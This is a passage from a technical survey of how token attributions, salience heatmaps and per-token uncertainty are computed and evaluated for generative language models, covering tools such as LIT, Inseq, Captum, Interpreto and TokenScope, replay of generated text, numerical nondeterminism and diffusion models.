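Here z_i is 1 if token i was present and 0 if it was hidden, and the weight w_i is the token's score. LIME can detect the influence of a repeated fact because some combinations hide both copies. The linear model still can't represent effects that depend on several words together, such as "not" reversing the meaning of "good".

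Hiding words also produces strange text, and a model may respond to it differently than to normal text. For this reason, ReAGent, a method that *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes in its comparisons, replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. A second language model proposes the replacements, which requires more computation.

Some commercial services return only text. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) handles this case by masking one prompt token, generating a new answer and measuring how much its meaning differs from the original answer's. Because the model is free to write a new text, this explains something slightly different from occlusion with a fixed output, which measures how much less probable the original text becomes.

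### From one token to a whole output

Each output token has its own list of scores, so an output of m tokens has m lists. These form a matrix A, where A_ij is the influence of token i on output token j. The matrix has to include earlier output tokens as well as the prompt, because the model reads both at every step. Dong and colleagues therefore use a matrix of size (n + m) × m for a prompt of n tokens.

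*Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model continued "To innovate one should" with "think outside the box". The model gave "think" a probability of 0.5, and "innovate" was an important influence on that choice. The next three words had probabilities of 0.82, 0.94 and 0.99, and the influence shifted to the part of the idiom that the model had already written. An attribution matrix that covered only the prompt would therefore leave out most of what influenced the choice of "box".

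Including earlier output can lead to a different mistake, which Nguyen (2026) calls the self-attribution fallacy in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*. In Nguyen's example, a developer's model puts an invented fact in a summary, and the heatmap is darkest over the summary's own preceding words. The developer concludes that the source document played no part, but the heatmap only shows which tokens helped predict the next one.

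Nguyen measured how large the effect can be by applying integrated gradients to short answers that OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, gave to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier output received 29% of the total influence, the question 25%, and the system prompt, which contains general instructions, 10%. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, especially a contentless one that marks the start of the text. When Nguyen held the earlier output fixed and scored only the prompt, on average nearly half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed.

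Holding the earlier output fixed can miss some of the prompt's influence, because the prompt may have acted through that output. Walker and Ewetz (2025) trace this indirect influence in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, P and Q, and the output has two, Y and Z. The influence on Y is 0.8 from P and 0.2 from Q, and the influence on Z is 0.1 from P, 0.3 from Q and 0.6 from Y.

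If an analyst drops Y and rescales the rest, as Dong and colleagues do with earlier output, P gets 0.25 of the credit for Z and Q gets 0.75. Walker and Ewetz instead pass Y's share back to the tokens that influenced Y. P then gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, and Q gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, so the ranking reverses. For longer outputs, they put each token's incoming influences in a row of a matrix W and add up routes of every length:

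W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because influence only runs forwards through the text.

The method, CAGE, discards negative scores and assumes that influence multiplies along a route, which a transformer doesn't guarantee. Walker and Ewetz tested it with four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on multi-step reasoning tasks. It improved faithfulness over methods that count only direct influence, with average gains of up to 40%. These gains are relative, so they don't show how faithful its scores are in absolute terms.

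### Sequence Salience

Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, describe LIT's Sequence Salience module, which they designed for developers working on long prompts. LIT's Python program handles three types of request for it:

1. generate() takes a prompt and returns one or more answers.
2. tokenize() splits a text into tokens.
3. salience() takes a prompt, an output and a target mask, and returns a score for every token before the target.

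The target mask is a list with a 1 for each output token the user wants to explain and a 0 for every other token. The software replays the output by teacher forcing and calculates the loss for each token, which is its negative log-probability. It multiplies the losses by the mask, which sets those of unselected tokens to zero, and takes the gradient of the sum. Users can choose between the gradient norm and gradient-dot-input. Tenney and colleagues chose these methods because they need only one run through the model, however many output tokens the user selects.

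That saving can make an earlier word look less important than it was. If the word raised one selected token's score and lowered another's, the two gradients can partly cancel in the total. Selecting the tokens one at a time would show both effects.

Thousands of token scores are hard to read, so the module adds them up by word, sentence, line or paragraph. Summing favours long segments, since a paragraph of 100 tokens that each score 0.01 gets the same total as a single token that scores 1. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments may also draw readers' attention, but say this hasn't been a major problem in their own use.

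#### The restaurant menu

*Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, an online tutorial for the Learning Interpretability Tool, describes a developer using Gemma, a family of Google models, to recommend dishes. The prompt contains three worked examples, each with the diner's likes and dislikes, a dish, an analysis and a recommendation. The developer then asks about quiche Lorraine for someone who likes cheese and can't eat eggs. The model's response mentions that the dish contains eggs, but still describes it as "worth trying".

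The developer selects the recommendation and switches to sentence-level scores. The instruction at the top of the prompt scores highest, followed by the analysis lines in the worked examples. The highest-scoring analysis line is from an example about onion soup, in which the diner dislikes onions. That line is correct that the soup contains onions, but the next line reads "You have to try it." The developer corrects the second line and reruns the model, which then gives a suitable recommendation.

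Salience led the developer to the right example, but the darkest line in that example was correct. The developer found the mistake by reading the line below the darkest one. The evidence that the mistake mattered is that the output improved in the second run, after the developer changed the recommendation. According to the tutorial, the heatmap looked largely the same as before.

The opposite happened in another test with the same prompt. The developer added two principles, one of which asked for clear advice about dietary restrictions, and then moved them from the beginning of the prompt to just before the new question. The heatmap changed greatly, but the recommendation only became shorter and its meaning stayed the same.

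#### The arithmetic problem

The tutorial's last example is a school maths problem about a snack booth. The booth takes in $1,000 and pays $105 in costs, so it earns $895. The model sets up the right subtraction but answers $995. The heatmap shows similar scores for the two numbers in the subtraction and all the intermediate results before it.

The dataset marks each calculation with a special annotation, and the developer suspects that these annotations distract the model. Without them, the heatmap is much more concentrated on the relevant numbers, but the answer is still wrong. A larger Gemma model also gives a wrong answer, with a similar heatmap.

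The tutorial also compares the heatmap for the wrong answer with the one for the correct answer, which the developer supplies as the target. The two heatmaps look much alike, so in this case the scores showed which numbers the model was sensitive to but not whether it would subtract them correctly.

### Inseq, Captum and Interpreto

Researchers who want the scores as data usually use a programming library, such as Inseq. Captum is a general library for explaining neural networks, and its *LLM Attribution Classes* page describes the functions for language models. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer library that covers both classifiers and generators.

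| | Inseq | Captum | Interpreto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that receives scores | Prompt and, optionally, earlier output | Prompt | Prompt and earlier output |
| Methods | 11, including gradients, altered inputs and attention weights | 5 that alter the prompt, plus gradient methods | 10, of which 6 use gradients and 4 alter the input |
| Additional measures | Probability, entropy, perplexity and others at each step | Output probabilities | Two faithfulness tests for the finished scores |

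Sarti and colleagues call Inseq's additional measures "step functions". Inseq shows their values beside the salience scores, and a user can also have a salience method explain one of these values, for example to find out which words made the model uncertain.

By default, Captum's functions explain a token's log-probability, while Interpreto explains its logit. The log-probability also depends on the logits of all the other candidate tokens. Nguyen ranked the same prompt tokens by their influence on each quantity, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.57. Heatmaps from the two libraries can therefore differ even if both use integrated gradients on the same text.

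Poché and colleagues report that an attribution typically takes 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which take seconds. Longer texts can require far more computation. Occlusion needs about one pass for each piece of text it hides, so a 1,000-token prompt with 50 sentences takes about 1,000 passes when hiding one token at a time and about 50 when hiding one sentence at a time. Integrated gradients with 16 steps takes 8,000 gradient computations to fill in the matrix for a 500-token answer.

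The libraries have options that save time or memory. Inseq can restrict the analysis to part of the output and can load a model with less precise numbers to save memory. Captum can process a prompt and its answer in one pass instead of token by token, although the logits may then differ slightly. With LIME, Captum scores only the answer as a whole, so it can't produce a matrix.

Like Inseq, the other two libraries accept a finished text as the target. Poché and colleagues recommend generating the text first and then passing it to Interpreto.

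### Why this token and not that one?

Many influences on a token have nothing to do with the question an analyst cares about. After "Can you stop the dog from", a model needs a word like "barking", partly because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing". Contrastive attribution filters out such shared influences by explaining the difference between two candidates:

f = p("barking") − p("crying")

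"Barking" and "crying" both fit the grammar, so the influence of "from" largely cancels. Sarti and colleagues explain that the remaining scores highlight "dog", the reason for choosing "barking" over "crying".

The same team's study of Turkish occupations, in which a translation model almost always wrote "he" for a pronoun with no gender, included a contrastive comparison. For each of the 49 occupations, Sarti and colleagues compared the results for "He" and "She" and checked them against the percentage of women in that occupation in the US. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

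τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The probability of "She" or "He" on its own had almost no correlation with how gender-imbalanced an occupation was (τ = 0.01). The difference between the two probabilities correlated more strongly with the percentage of women in the occupation (τ = −0.44), so the advantage of "He" tended to be smaller in occupations with more women. For "teknisyen" ("technician"), "He" was 46 percentage points more probable than "She".

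Sarti and colleagues take this as support for contrastive methods, but it supports contrastive measurement more strongly than contrastive salience. The difference in the occupation word's scores had a τ of about zero with two gradient methods and a statistically insignificant 0.17 with integrated gradients.

The result may be partly due to how they calculated the difference. They scored "he" and "she" separately and subtracted one score from the other, instead of taking the gradient of the difference in probability. When a model has only two likely pronouns, any change that raises the probability of one lowers the probability of the other by about the same amount. The two gradients then point in opposite directions but have similar lengths, so subtracting one length from the other leaves almost nothing.

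A contrastive pair can also test a hypothesis. In the Dutch mistranslation of "The teacher loses her job", the masculine noun "leraar" had a score of 0.13, which suggested that it had contributed to the wrong pronoun. Sarti and colleagues replaced it with the gender-neutral "leerkracht" and ran the sentence again. The probability of the correct pronoun, "haar", rose by 0.20, which is much better evidence of the noun's influence than the original score.

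Inseq's 2024 version extends the idea to documents that a user supplies with a question. It first finds the output tokens whose predictions change when the documents are missing, then looks for the passages responsible for those changes. In one demonstration about Hawaii, the documents had little influence on the main answer. Sarti and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised the answer, so they repeated the question without the documents, and the model still answered correctly.

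### Do the scores match what the model does?

A salience map is faithful if it matches what determined the output. Madsen and colleagues split this into two conditions. The map's scores should predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changed inputs should be of a kind included in the model's training data. They argue that gradient methods fail the first condition, since a gradient describes tiny changes and people care about removing whole words. Methods that hide words fail the second, since ordinary language models weren't trained on texts with missing words.

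Researchers rarely know the true reasons for an output, so they have nothing to check the scores against. In 2022, Bastings and colleagues got around this by adding artificial shortcuts to the training data of text classifiers, such as a word that gave away the label. They then checked whether salience methods ranked the planted words at the top. Tenney and colleagues report that the results depended on the model and the task, and that Bastings and colleagues recommended the gradient norm as a good default. But a classifier makes a single prediction, so the study didn't test how influence builds up over a long output.

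For generated text, most evaluations remove the highest-scoring words or keep only those words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the top-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. A faithful map should produce a large drop for comprehensiveness and a small one for sufficiency.

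Nguyen ran similar tests on the 120 factual questions, removing or restoring up to 12 tokens in order of their scores. Integrated gradients beat random orderings for 91% of output tokens when removing and 78% when restoring. These results are encouraging, but random ordering is a weak baseline, and the answers had at most 16 tokens.

Nguyen also found that completeness, the main mathematical appeal of integrated gradients, is a poor guide to whether a map is useful. OLMoE sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. Its choice of experts can switch abruptly along the line from the baseline to the real input, and gradients don't capture such jumps. Even with 200 steps, the scores typically left 47% of the change in the output unexplained. Holding the choice of experts constant cut this to 17%. Yet the size of the error was only weakly related to how well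 the map performed in the removal and restoration tests.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, reached a more sceptical result. They started from a flaw in an earlier test, which kept each word with a probability equal to its score. This gave an unfair advantage to methods that scored everything highly, because the test kept more of their words. On a set of film reviews, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 18 with integrated gradients. Random scores also did better on the sufficiency test, at 0.132 compared with 0.089.

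To correct this, Huang and Chan raised all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method kept the same expected share of words, π:

(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π

In this formula, m is the number of words in the input. The test varied π from 5% to 95% and measured how far the model's predicted distribution moved. It covered seven existing methods, the paper's new method and random scores, with Llama and Mistral models of about 8 billion parameters. Three of the five datasets involved classification and two open-ended writing.

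On average, all the existing methods beat random scores for sufficiency, but the results for comprehensiveness were less clear. With one model, the existing methods scored between 0.490 and 0.517, and random scores got 0.499. With the other, random scores got 0.779. Four methods did clearly better than that and three did slightly worse, but more than half of the four methods' advantage came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Huang and Chan's own method had the best average comprehensiveness with both models, at 0.520 and 0.919.

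The methods' advantage also appeared only when the test kept more than about half of the words. This matters in practice because people usually look at the few darkest words on a heatmap. Huang and Chan suggest that the methods may rank the top words badly, or that the models may need a lot of surrounding text to do the task at all.

A low comprehensiveness score doesn't always mean a map is wrong. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed the sentences each method ranked as most important and had the model write its answer again. Models could still produce plausible text from memory, which limited how well any method could score. The removed sentence might have determined the original answer even though the model had another way to reach it.

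User studies measure whether explanations seem plausible to people. In one by Dong and colleagues, participants judged the explanations reasonable and accurate in more than 80% of cases, but they couldn't observe what had determined the output. A map that highlights "terrible" in a negative review will seem right to most people whether or not the model relied on that word.

Tool developers acknowledge these weaknesses. Tenney and colleagues concede that most salience methods "do not causally predict model behavior". Sarti and colleagues advise against using Inseq's explanations in high-risk settings, and Poché and colleagues tell users to confirm findings with other tests, such as editing the input.

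Tenney and colleagues reply that the scores are still useful hints about where to look, because a developer can edit the prompt and see the result immediately. This defence is reasonable for debugging, where a bad hint leads only to a wasted edit. It is weaker for someone who has to explain a past decision and can't treat the explanation as a first guess.

The defence also assumes that salience leads people to useful edits faster than reading the prompt does. The Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial asks readers how long they took to spot the mistake in the onion soup example, but reports no timings with or without the heatmap.

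## Why the analysis runs after generation, and what it can recover

In the restaurant example, the developer asked for a heatmap only after the model had recommended the quiche, but a tool could have computed salience as the model generated each token. An autoregressive model can't use later tokens, so everything that influenced a token is already available when the sampler picks it. Tools run the analysis afterward mainly because of how they connect to models and what their users ask.

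### Reasons for waiting

A wrapper's predict() function normally returns a finished text to LIT. A programmer can make the function save the probabilities at each step, but LIT still receives them together with the text.

Gradient methods need a target. Before the sampler picks a token, every entry in the vocabulary is a possible target, and explaining all of them would take tens of thousands of gradients. Afterwards, the chosen token is the obvious target at each position. Users also tend to ask about a whole sentence, such as a bad recommendation, and they can't select it until the model has written it.

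Metrics such as BLEU need complete answers too, and a maths solution often has no answer to mark until its last line.

The remaining reason is speed. A transformer can process all 500 tokens of a finished answer in one forward pass, but it needs 500 passes to generate them. According to Google PAIR, LIT's cache lets people use large models interactively, and Sequence Salience also has a cache. Collecting data during generation slows generation. Esmaeili acknowledges that extracting and transferring such detailed data prevents TokenScope from matching the speed of software built for deployment.

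When a user edits a prompt in Sequence Salience, the module calls generate() and then runs salience() on the result, as Tenney and colleagues describe. Inseq and Interpreto also analyze finished texts.

### TokenScope's criticism of LIT

In the July 2026 TokenScope paper, Esmaeili describes a gap in existing tools, writing that LIT and Phoenix "do not expose decoding-time token probabilities, alternative candidates, or uncertainty metrics during generation".

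If this means that LIT can't show such numbers at all, it is mostly wrong. LIT can display token probabilities and scored candidates from beam search, and Google PAIR's manual lists a data type for possible tokens and their scores at every position. The 2020 LIT paper, which Esmaeili cites, includes the probability that T5 gave to the word "by" in its garbled cricket summary.

Google PAIR's documentation lists only one default metric for generated text, BLEU, so a programmer who wants to measure uncertainty has to add a metric for it.

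The claim is also correct if "during generation" means "while the model is writing". Because predict() returns nothing until the text is complete, a LIT user can't watch the probabilities appear or step in partway through. LIT also shows token probabilities only if the wrapper returns them, whereas TokenScope routinely records them. Esmaeili gives no separate evidence about Phoenix.

### Replaying a text

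Seeing the probabilities late doesn't necessarily mean losing any. Let c be the full context, meaning everything the model read before it started writing, and let θ be the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The distribution at step t is then

p_t = softmax(g_θ(c, y_1, …, y_(t−1)))

Here g_θ is the fixed function that turns the context and the earlier output into logits, so the same inputs give the same distribution. The sampler and its random numbers aren't in the formula, so they affect p_t only through the tokens already chosen, which are in the finished text.

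A 500-token answer contains all 500 prefixes the model used to write it, starting with the empty one. An analyst who has the weights, the exact tokens and the full context can therefore run the answer back through the model and recover the next-token distribution at every step, apart from rounding errors. LIT's reference scores come from the same kind of calculation.

The same argument applies to hidden states and attention weights, which depend on the same inputs. TokenScope records each token's probability and rank, the leading alternatives and the attention weights. An analyst could calculate all of these later from the same model and tokens. Recording them live is most useful when someone wants to intervene during generation, or when the model's weights, the tokens or the context won't be available afterwards.

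### What the text leaves out

We can learn only a little about the sampler from a finished text. Suppose the toy model wrote "After lunch she made a pot of coffee". Replaying the model at a temperature of 1 gives "tea" a probability of 0.50 and "coffee" 0.30, so the sampler wasn't greedy, because a greedy sampler would have chosen "tea". But we can't infer the temperature from this one word, because "coffee" is about as likely at a temperature of 0.5, where its probability is 0.25. We also can't recover the random number the sampler drew, since at a temperature of 1 any number between 0.50 and 0.80 would have produced "coffee".

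Longer texts provide more clues about the sampling settings. If a text includes a token that ranked 60th, the sampler can't have used top-k with k = 50. If every token in a 500-token text ranked first, the sampler probably used greedy choice or a very low temperature. These clues narrow down the settings but don't identify them exactly.

The final text from beam search doesn't include the partial texts that the search discarded. Beam search uses no random numbers, though, so rerunning it with the same model and number of beams should recover them, unless rounding errors change the result of a close comparison.

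Good records can fill most of these gaps:

| Missing from the text | What a log can keep |
|---|---|
| Sampler settings | Temperature, top-k, top-p and the order of the steps |
| Random draws | The random number used at each step, or the seed that produced them |
| Discarded beams | The partial texts and their scores |
| Token boundaries | The ID number of every token |
| Model version | An exact version name, or the weights if the analyst has them |
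| Hidden context | The complete input, including system prompts and tool results |
| Computing conditions | Number format, hardware, software and batch size |

The model version is the hardest to preserve. Berry notes that companies often update a commercial model's weights, safety filters and routing without changing its name. LLMbench can export the prompt, the outputs, the log-probabilities, the model's name, the temperature and the time. A reader can then return to the original probabilities even if the model has since changed, but can't test a new hypothesis on the old model, for example by deleting a word from the prompt.

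Saved probabilities can also be ambiguous, because some software reports a token's probability before the sampler's adjustments and some reports it afterwards. With top-p at 0.9, for instance, the toy sampler drew "coffee" with a probability of 0.32, although the model had given it 0.30. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends that the sampler report the distribution it actually drew from. An analyst studying the model itself would also want the unadjusted probability.

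Many services add a system prompt that the user never sees, and an agent may read web pages or files that don't appear in its final answer. Replaying the answer without this hidden context gives the probabilities for a different input.

The software around an agent makes this harder. *Polar* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, notes that a provider's interface may return text, structured tool requests or separate reasoning fields instead of the exact tokens and their log-probabilities. The system itself records the prompt context, the generated tokens and, optionally, their log-probabilities.

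### Recovering the token boundaries

Saved text doesn't show how it was divided into tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gives the example of "cat" with a space before it, which can be a single token, a space followed by "cat", or several smaller pieces. The number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the length of the text. A string of 20 characters has 19 places where a boundary could fall, so it would have 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible divisions if every piece were in the vocabulary.

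The tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, always divides a given text in the same way. But a model can generate a division the tokenizer would never produce, as *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) discusses. If a model generates "c" and then "at", the reader sees "cat", but tokenizing the text again gives the single token "cat".

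Replay then calculates the probability of a token the model didn't choose and changes the prefix for every later position. The effect may be small, but the analyst can't tell from the text alone whether the replayed tokens differ from the generated ones.

Developers who use reinforcement learning have studied this problem closely because they rely on replay. During training, a model writes answers and learns from the scores they receive. An inference engine generates the answers quickly, then a separate training engine runs them through the model again to calculate how to adjust the weights. If the training engine receives different tokens, the model learns from tokens it didn't generate.

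*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a further complication in conversations with several turns. The software around an agent usually stores the model's first answer as text and sends it back as part of the next prompt, where the tokenizer may divide it into different tokens. The software may also change the spacing or repair invalid formatting before sending it. The model may therefore generate its second answer from a version of the first that differs from its original output.

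A single clean transcript can therefore be wrong for one of the two answers, because replaying the first requires the tokens the model generated, while replaying the second requires the tokens it later read.

The remedy is to keep the token IDs. *ProRL Agent* (2026) presents a training system that stores the input tokens, output tokens and log-probabilities with each message during generation. On later turns, the system reuses the original IDs and tokenizes only the new messages, so an earlier answer keeps the same tokens the model generated.

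### Rounding errors

Replaying the right tokens rarely reproduces the original numbers exactly. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an inference engine and a training engine assign different probabilities to the same token even when both use the same weights.

The cause is rounding, because computers store a model's numbers with limited precision. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares BF16, which is common in practice and has 7 bits for a number's digits, with FP16, which has 10, and FP32, which has 23. BF16 and FP16 both round 1.00012 to 1.0. The computer also rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In BF16, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 depends on which two numbers are added first, while in FP32 the two orders that Yuan and colleagues tried give the same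 result.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the change in order to the many parallel threads on a graphics processor (GPU), which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) quotes this explanation and calls it incomplete. On a GPU, the same matrix multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation mainly to batch size. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on the number of requests. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the probabilities that a user gets. The lab's explanation is convincing because the variation disappeared in its test when it used its own software, which keeps the order of addition fixed for every batch size.

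Replay alone can also change the order in which numbers are added. During generation, the model processes one new token at a time and reuses stored results for the earlier ones, whereas during replay it processes the whole text at once. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of software that works in blocks of 32 positions. If 80 positions are in storage and 48 are new, the software needs three blocks for the stored positions and two for the new ones. If it processes all 128 together, it needs four. The totals would be the same in exact arithmetic, but rounding may make them differ.

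Yuan and colleagues measured the size of these errors for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models solved maths and programming problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. They looked at the part of each output before the runs diverged, where every run had the same prefix. In this part, the standard deviation of the top token's probability averaged about 0.002 to 0.006 in BF16 and 0.0003 to 0.0009 in FP16, depending on the model, task and hardware. In FP32 it was close to zero.

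Errors of that size rarely affect an explanation. If a replay gave the Dutch word "zijn" a probability of 0.653 instead of 0.650, the analyst would still conclude that the mistranslation didn't come from randomly sampling an unlikely word.

But some errors are much larger than the average. In one BF16 example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, both were at about 46.6%, with "have" ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead. An analyst who replayed the second output under the first run's conditions would see "have" ranked second and might wrongly conclude that the sampler had picked at random.

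Gaps between inference and training engines can be more extreme. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that token probabilities differ little on average, but by as much as 1.0 in some cases. In those cases, one engine gives a token a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) lists several causes besides the order of addition. For example, inference engines often store intermediate attention results in 8-bit formats, while training engines use higher precision.

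Engineers can close these gaps, but this can slow generation. Thinking Machines Lab's fixed-order software initially took 55 seconds to produce 1,000 short outputs that normally took 26, and an improved version took 42. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) went further by using matching calculation routines in the training and inference engines. The two engines gave identical probabilities for every token, even though only the inference engine split the calculations within each layer across four GPUs.

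Yuan and colleagues' solution, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 but computes in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than running entirely in FP32, which takes about twice the memory and time of BF16.

The fixed-order routines still depend on the type of GPU, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). An analyst who wants an exact replay may therefore need the same type of GPU as well as the same software.

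### Re-running the prompt

Replay feeds the model the original token at each step, so a small rounding error can't change the text. Re-running sends the prompt again and lets the model write a new text. Rounding errors that barely affect a replay can change a re-run completely, because one different token changes the prefix for everything after it.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting where the model always picks the most likely next token. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

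Models that write long chains of reasoning have more opportunities to diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 500 maths problems with greedy decoding in 12 setups. In BF16, the outputs differed between setups for 99.6% of the problems, with the first difference at around token 65 on average. In FP32, the share fell to 2.2% according to the paper's main text, or 5.8% according to its appendix. By either figure, most of the variation came from low precision.

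Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same text. Yuan and colleagues note that a different order of computation can also change the sequence of random numbers.

When a user switches on LLMbench's probability display, Berry writes, the program sends the prompt to the model again and requests log-probabilities "alongside the response". Those probabilities belong to the new response, so they describe the text the user first read only if the model generates the same tokens again.

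Berry doesn't say whether LLMbench replaces the original answer on the screen with the new text. If it does, the colours match the new words, but the user no longer sees the original answer. If it doesn't, the colours may not match the words on the screen.

In Berry's own results, five answers by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to the same question about an essay by Italo Calvino had an average word overlap of only 42.4%. The 26th token in one of Gemini's answers to that question was "concerning", with a probability of 11.76%, while in another it was "intersects", with a probability of 1.63%. Both probabilities can be correct, but neither explains the other answer.

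It is better to request log-probabilities with the first response and save them. If an interface reports probabilities only for text it is currently generating, it cannot provide them for an older answer.

### Diffusion language models

The replay argument works because a finished autoregressive text contains every earlier stage of its generation. This isn't true of text from diffusion language models, which start with masked positions and fill them in over several denoising steps. At each step, they can use words on both sides of a gap.

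Suppose such a model writes "strong black tea" and fills one position per step. There are six possible orders. The model can use "tea" when choosing "black" only if it filled in "tea" earlier. The probability of "black" may be very different depending on the order, but the final text is the same. With 20 positions, the number of orders is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. If the model can also replace tokens that it filled in earlier, the final text won't contain all the tokens the model used.

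Saving the partly filled text at every step lets analysts replay generation one step at a time, because each saved state, together with the prompt and the weights, determines the model's next predictions. They can't do this from the final text alone.

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, analyse these intermediate states. Their method, DLIG, applies integrated gradients at a chosen layer and denoising step:

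1. It takes the partly filled text at step t and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens filled so far. (For two of the three tasks, the researchers adjust this score because the number of filled tokens grows.)
2. It records the layer's hidden states with the prompt present and again with the prompt masked, keeping the partly filled text the same.
3. It calculates integrated gradients for the score, using the hidden states with the prompt masked as the baseline.
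4. It adds up the values at each position to give every prompt token a score.

Repeating this for many layers and steps shows where in the network and when each part of the prompt mattered. Aswal and Hudelot tested the method on DiffuGPT-M, a 355-million-parameter model, using 64 denoising steps.

In the first task, the model had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It was biased towards "yes", with an accuracy of 90.8% when the meanings matched and 36.4% when they didn't. DLIG found no evidence that this was because "yes" and "no" answers used the prompt at different depths in the network. The average depth was just above layer 7 of 24 for both.

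However, the model was already confident at the first step when it answered "yes", while its "no" answers began only just above a probability of 0.5 and weakened slightly. The researchers read this directly from the probabilities at each step, so the finding required the intermediate states but not DLIG.

In the second task, the model had to follow a chain of facts to choose the correct one of two options. Aswal and Hudelot compared 286 successes with 69 failures, after excluding 145 outputs that didn't give a usable answer. In both groups, the influence was concentrated on the relevant facts to about the same extent. They conclude that the model found the right facts even when it answered wrongly. The result is evidence against the idea that irrelevant facts caused the wrong answers, but it rests on gradients, which measure sensitivity. Changing the model's hidden states directly would be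 a better test of whether it used the relevant facts.

In the third task, the model filled in the missing middle sentence of 1,000 five-sentence stories. In the early steps, how strongly the model relied on the surrounding sentences was unrelated to how closely its final sentence matched the original. A relationship appeared in the later steps and grew stronger, but averaging over all the steps hid it. The sentences matched the originals poorly, with an average ROUGE-1 score of about 12 out of 100, so the pattern may not hold for a more capable diffusion model.

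## Measuring uncertainty at each token during generation

Aswal and Hudelot spotted their diffusion model's bias towards "yes" by reading its probabilities at each step. TokenScope displays the same kind of information for autoregressive models as they generate text, mainly code. Esmaeili argues that this matters in programming because one wrong token can cause a syntax error, a bug or a call to the wrong function.

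### How TokenScope works

TokenScope consists of two servers and a web page. The generation server loads and runs a model. The orchestration server manages the user's session, sends requests to the generation server and calculates uncertainty measures from the results. The web page displays the text and the measures.

The user loads a model, enters a prompt and chooses greedy decoding, temperature sampling, top-k or top-p. Then, at every decoding step:

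1. The generation server calculates the next-token distribution and picks a token.
2. TokenScope records the token's probability and rank, the most probable alternatives and the attention weights.
3. It calculates further measures from the distribution, such as entropy.
4. It attaches these values to the token and streams them to the web page as the text appears.

In one example, the small open model Qwen2.5 Coder 1.5B receives "def sort(l):", the first line of a Python function, and writes the rest. The page shows the least probable tokens in red, the next in orange and dark yellow, and the most probable in black. A chart plots each measure across the function, and clicking a token shows its five most probable alternatives.

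### What each number measures

In the toy example, the next token after "After lunch she made a pot of" can be "tea", "coffee", "soup" or "glue". TokenScope's measures for that step depend on which token the sampler picks:

| | tea | coffee | soup | glue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Surprisal (bits) | 1.00 | 1.74 | 2.74 | 4.32 |
| Margin | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
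| Entropy (bits) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

TokenScope calls the chosen token's probability its "confidence score". A token with a score of 0.30 could be the most likely of many weak candidates or a distant second choice. Rank distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't show whether a second-ranked token trails the first by 0.20 or by 0.002. With greedy decoding, every chosen token ranks first, so rank can't distinguish between them.

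Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability:

surprisal(y_t) = −log p_t(y_t)

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. It contains the same information as the probability but is easier to add up over a text.

The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, here 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. It doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is spread across other tokens, so very different distributions can have the same margin. For example, the margin is 0.20 when two tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and also when one token has 0.21 and 79 others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.97 bits in the first case and 5.72 bits in the second.

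Entropy uses the whole distribution:

H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

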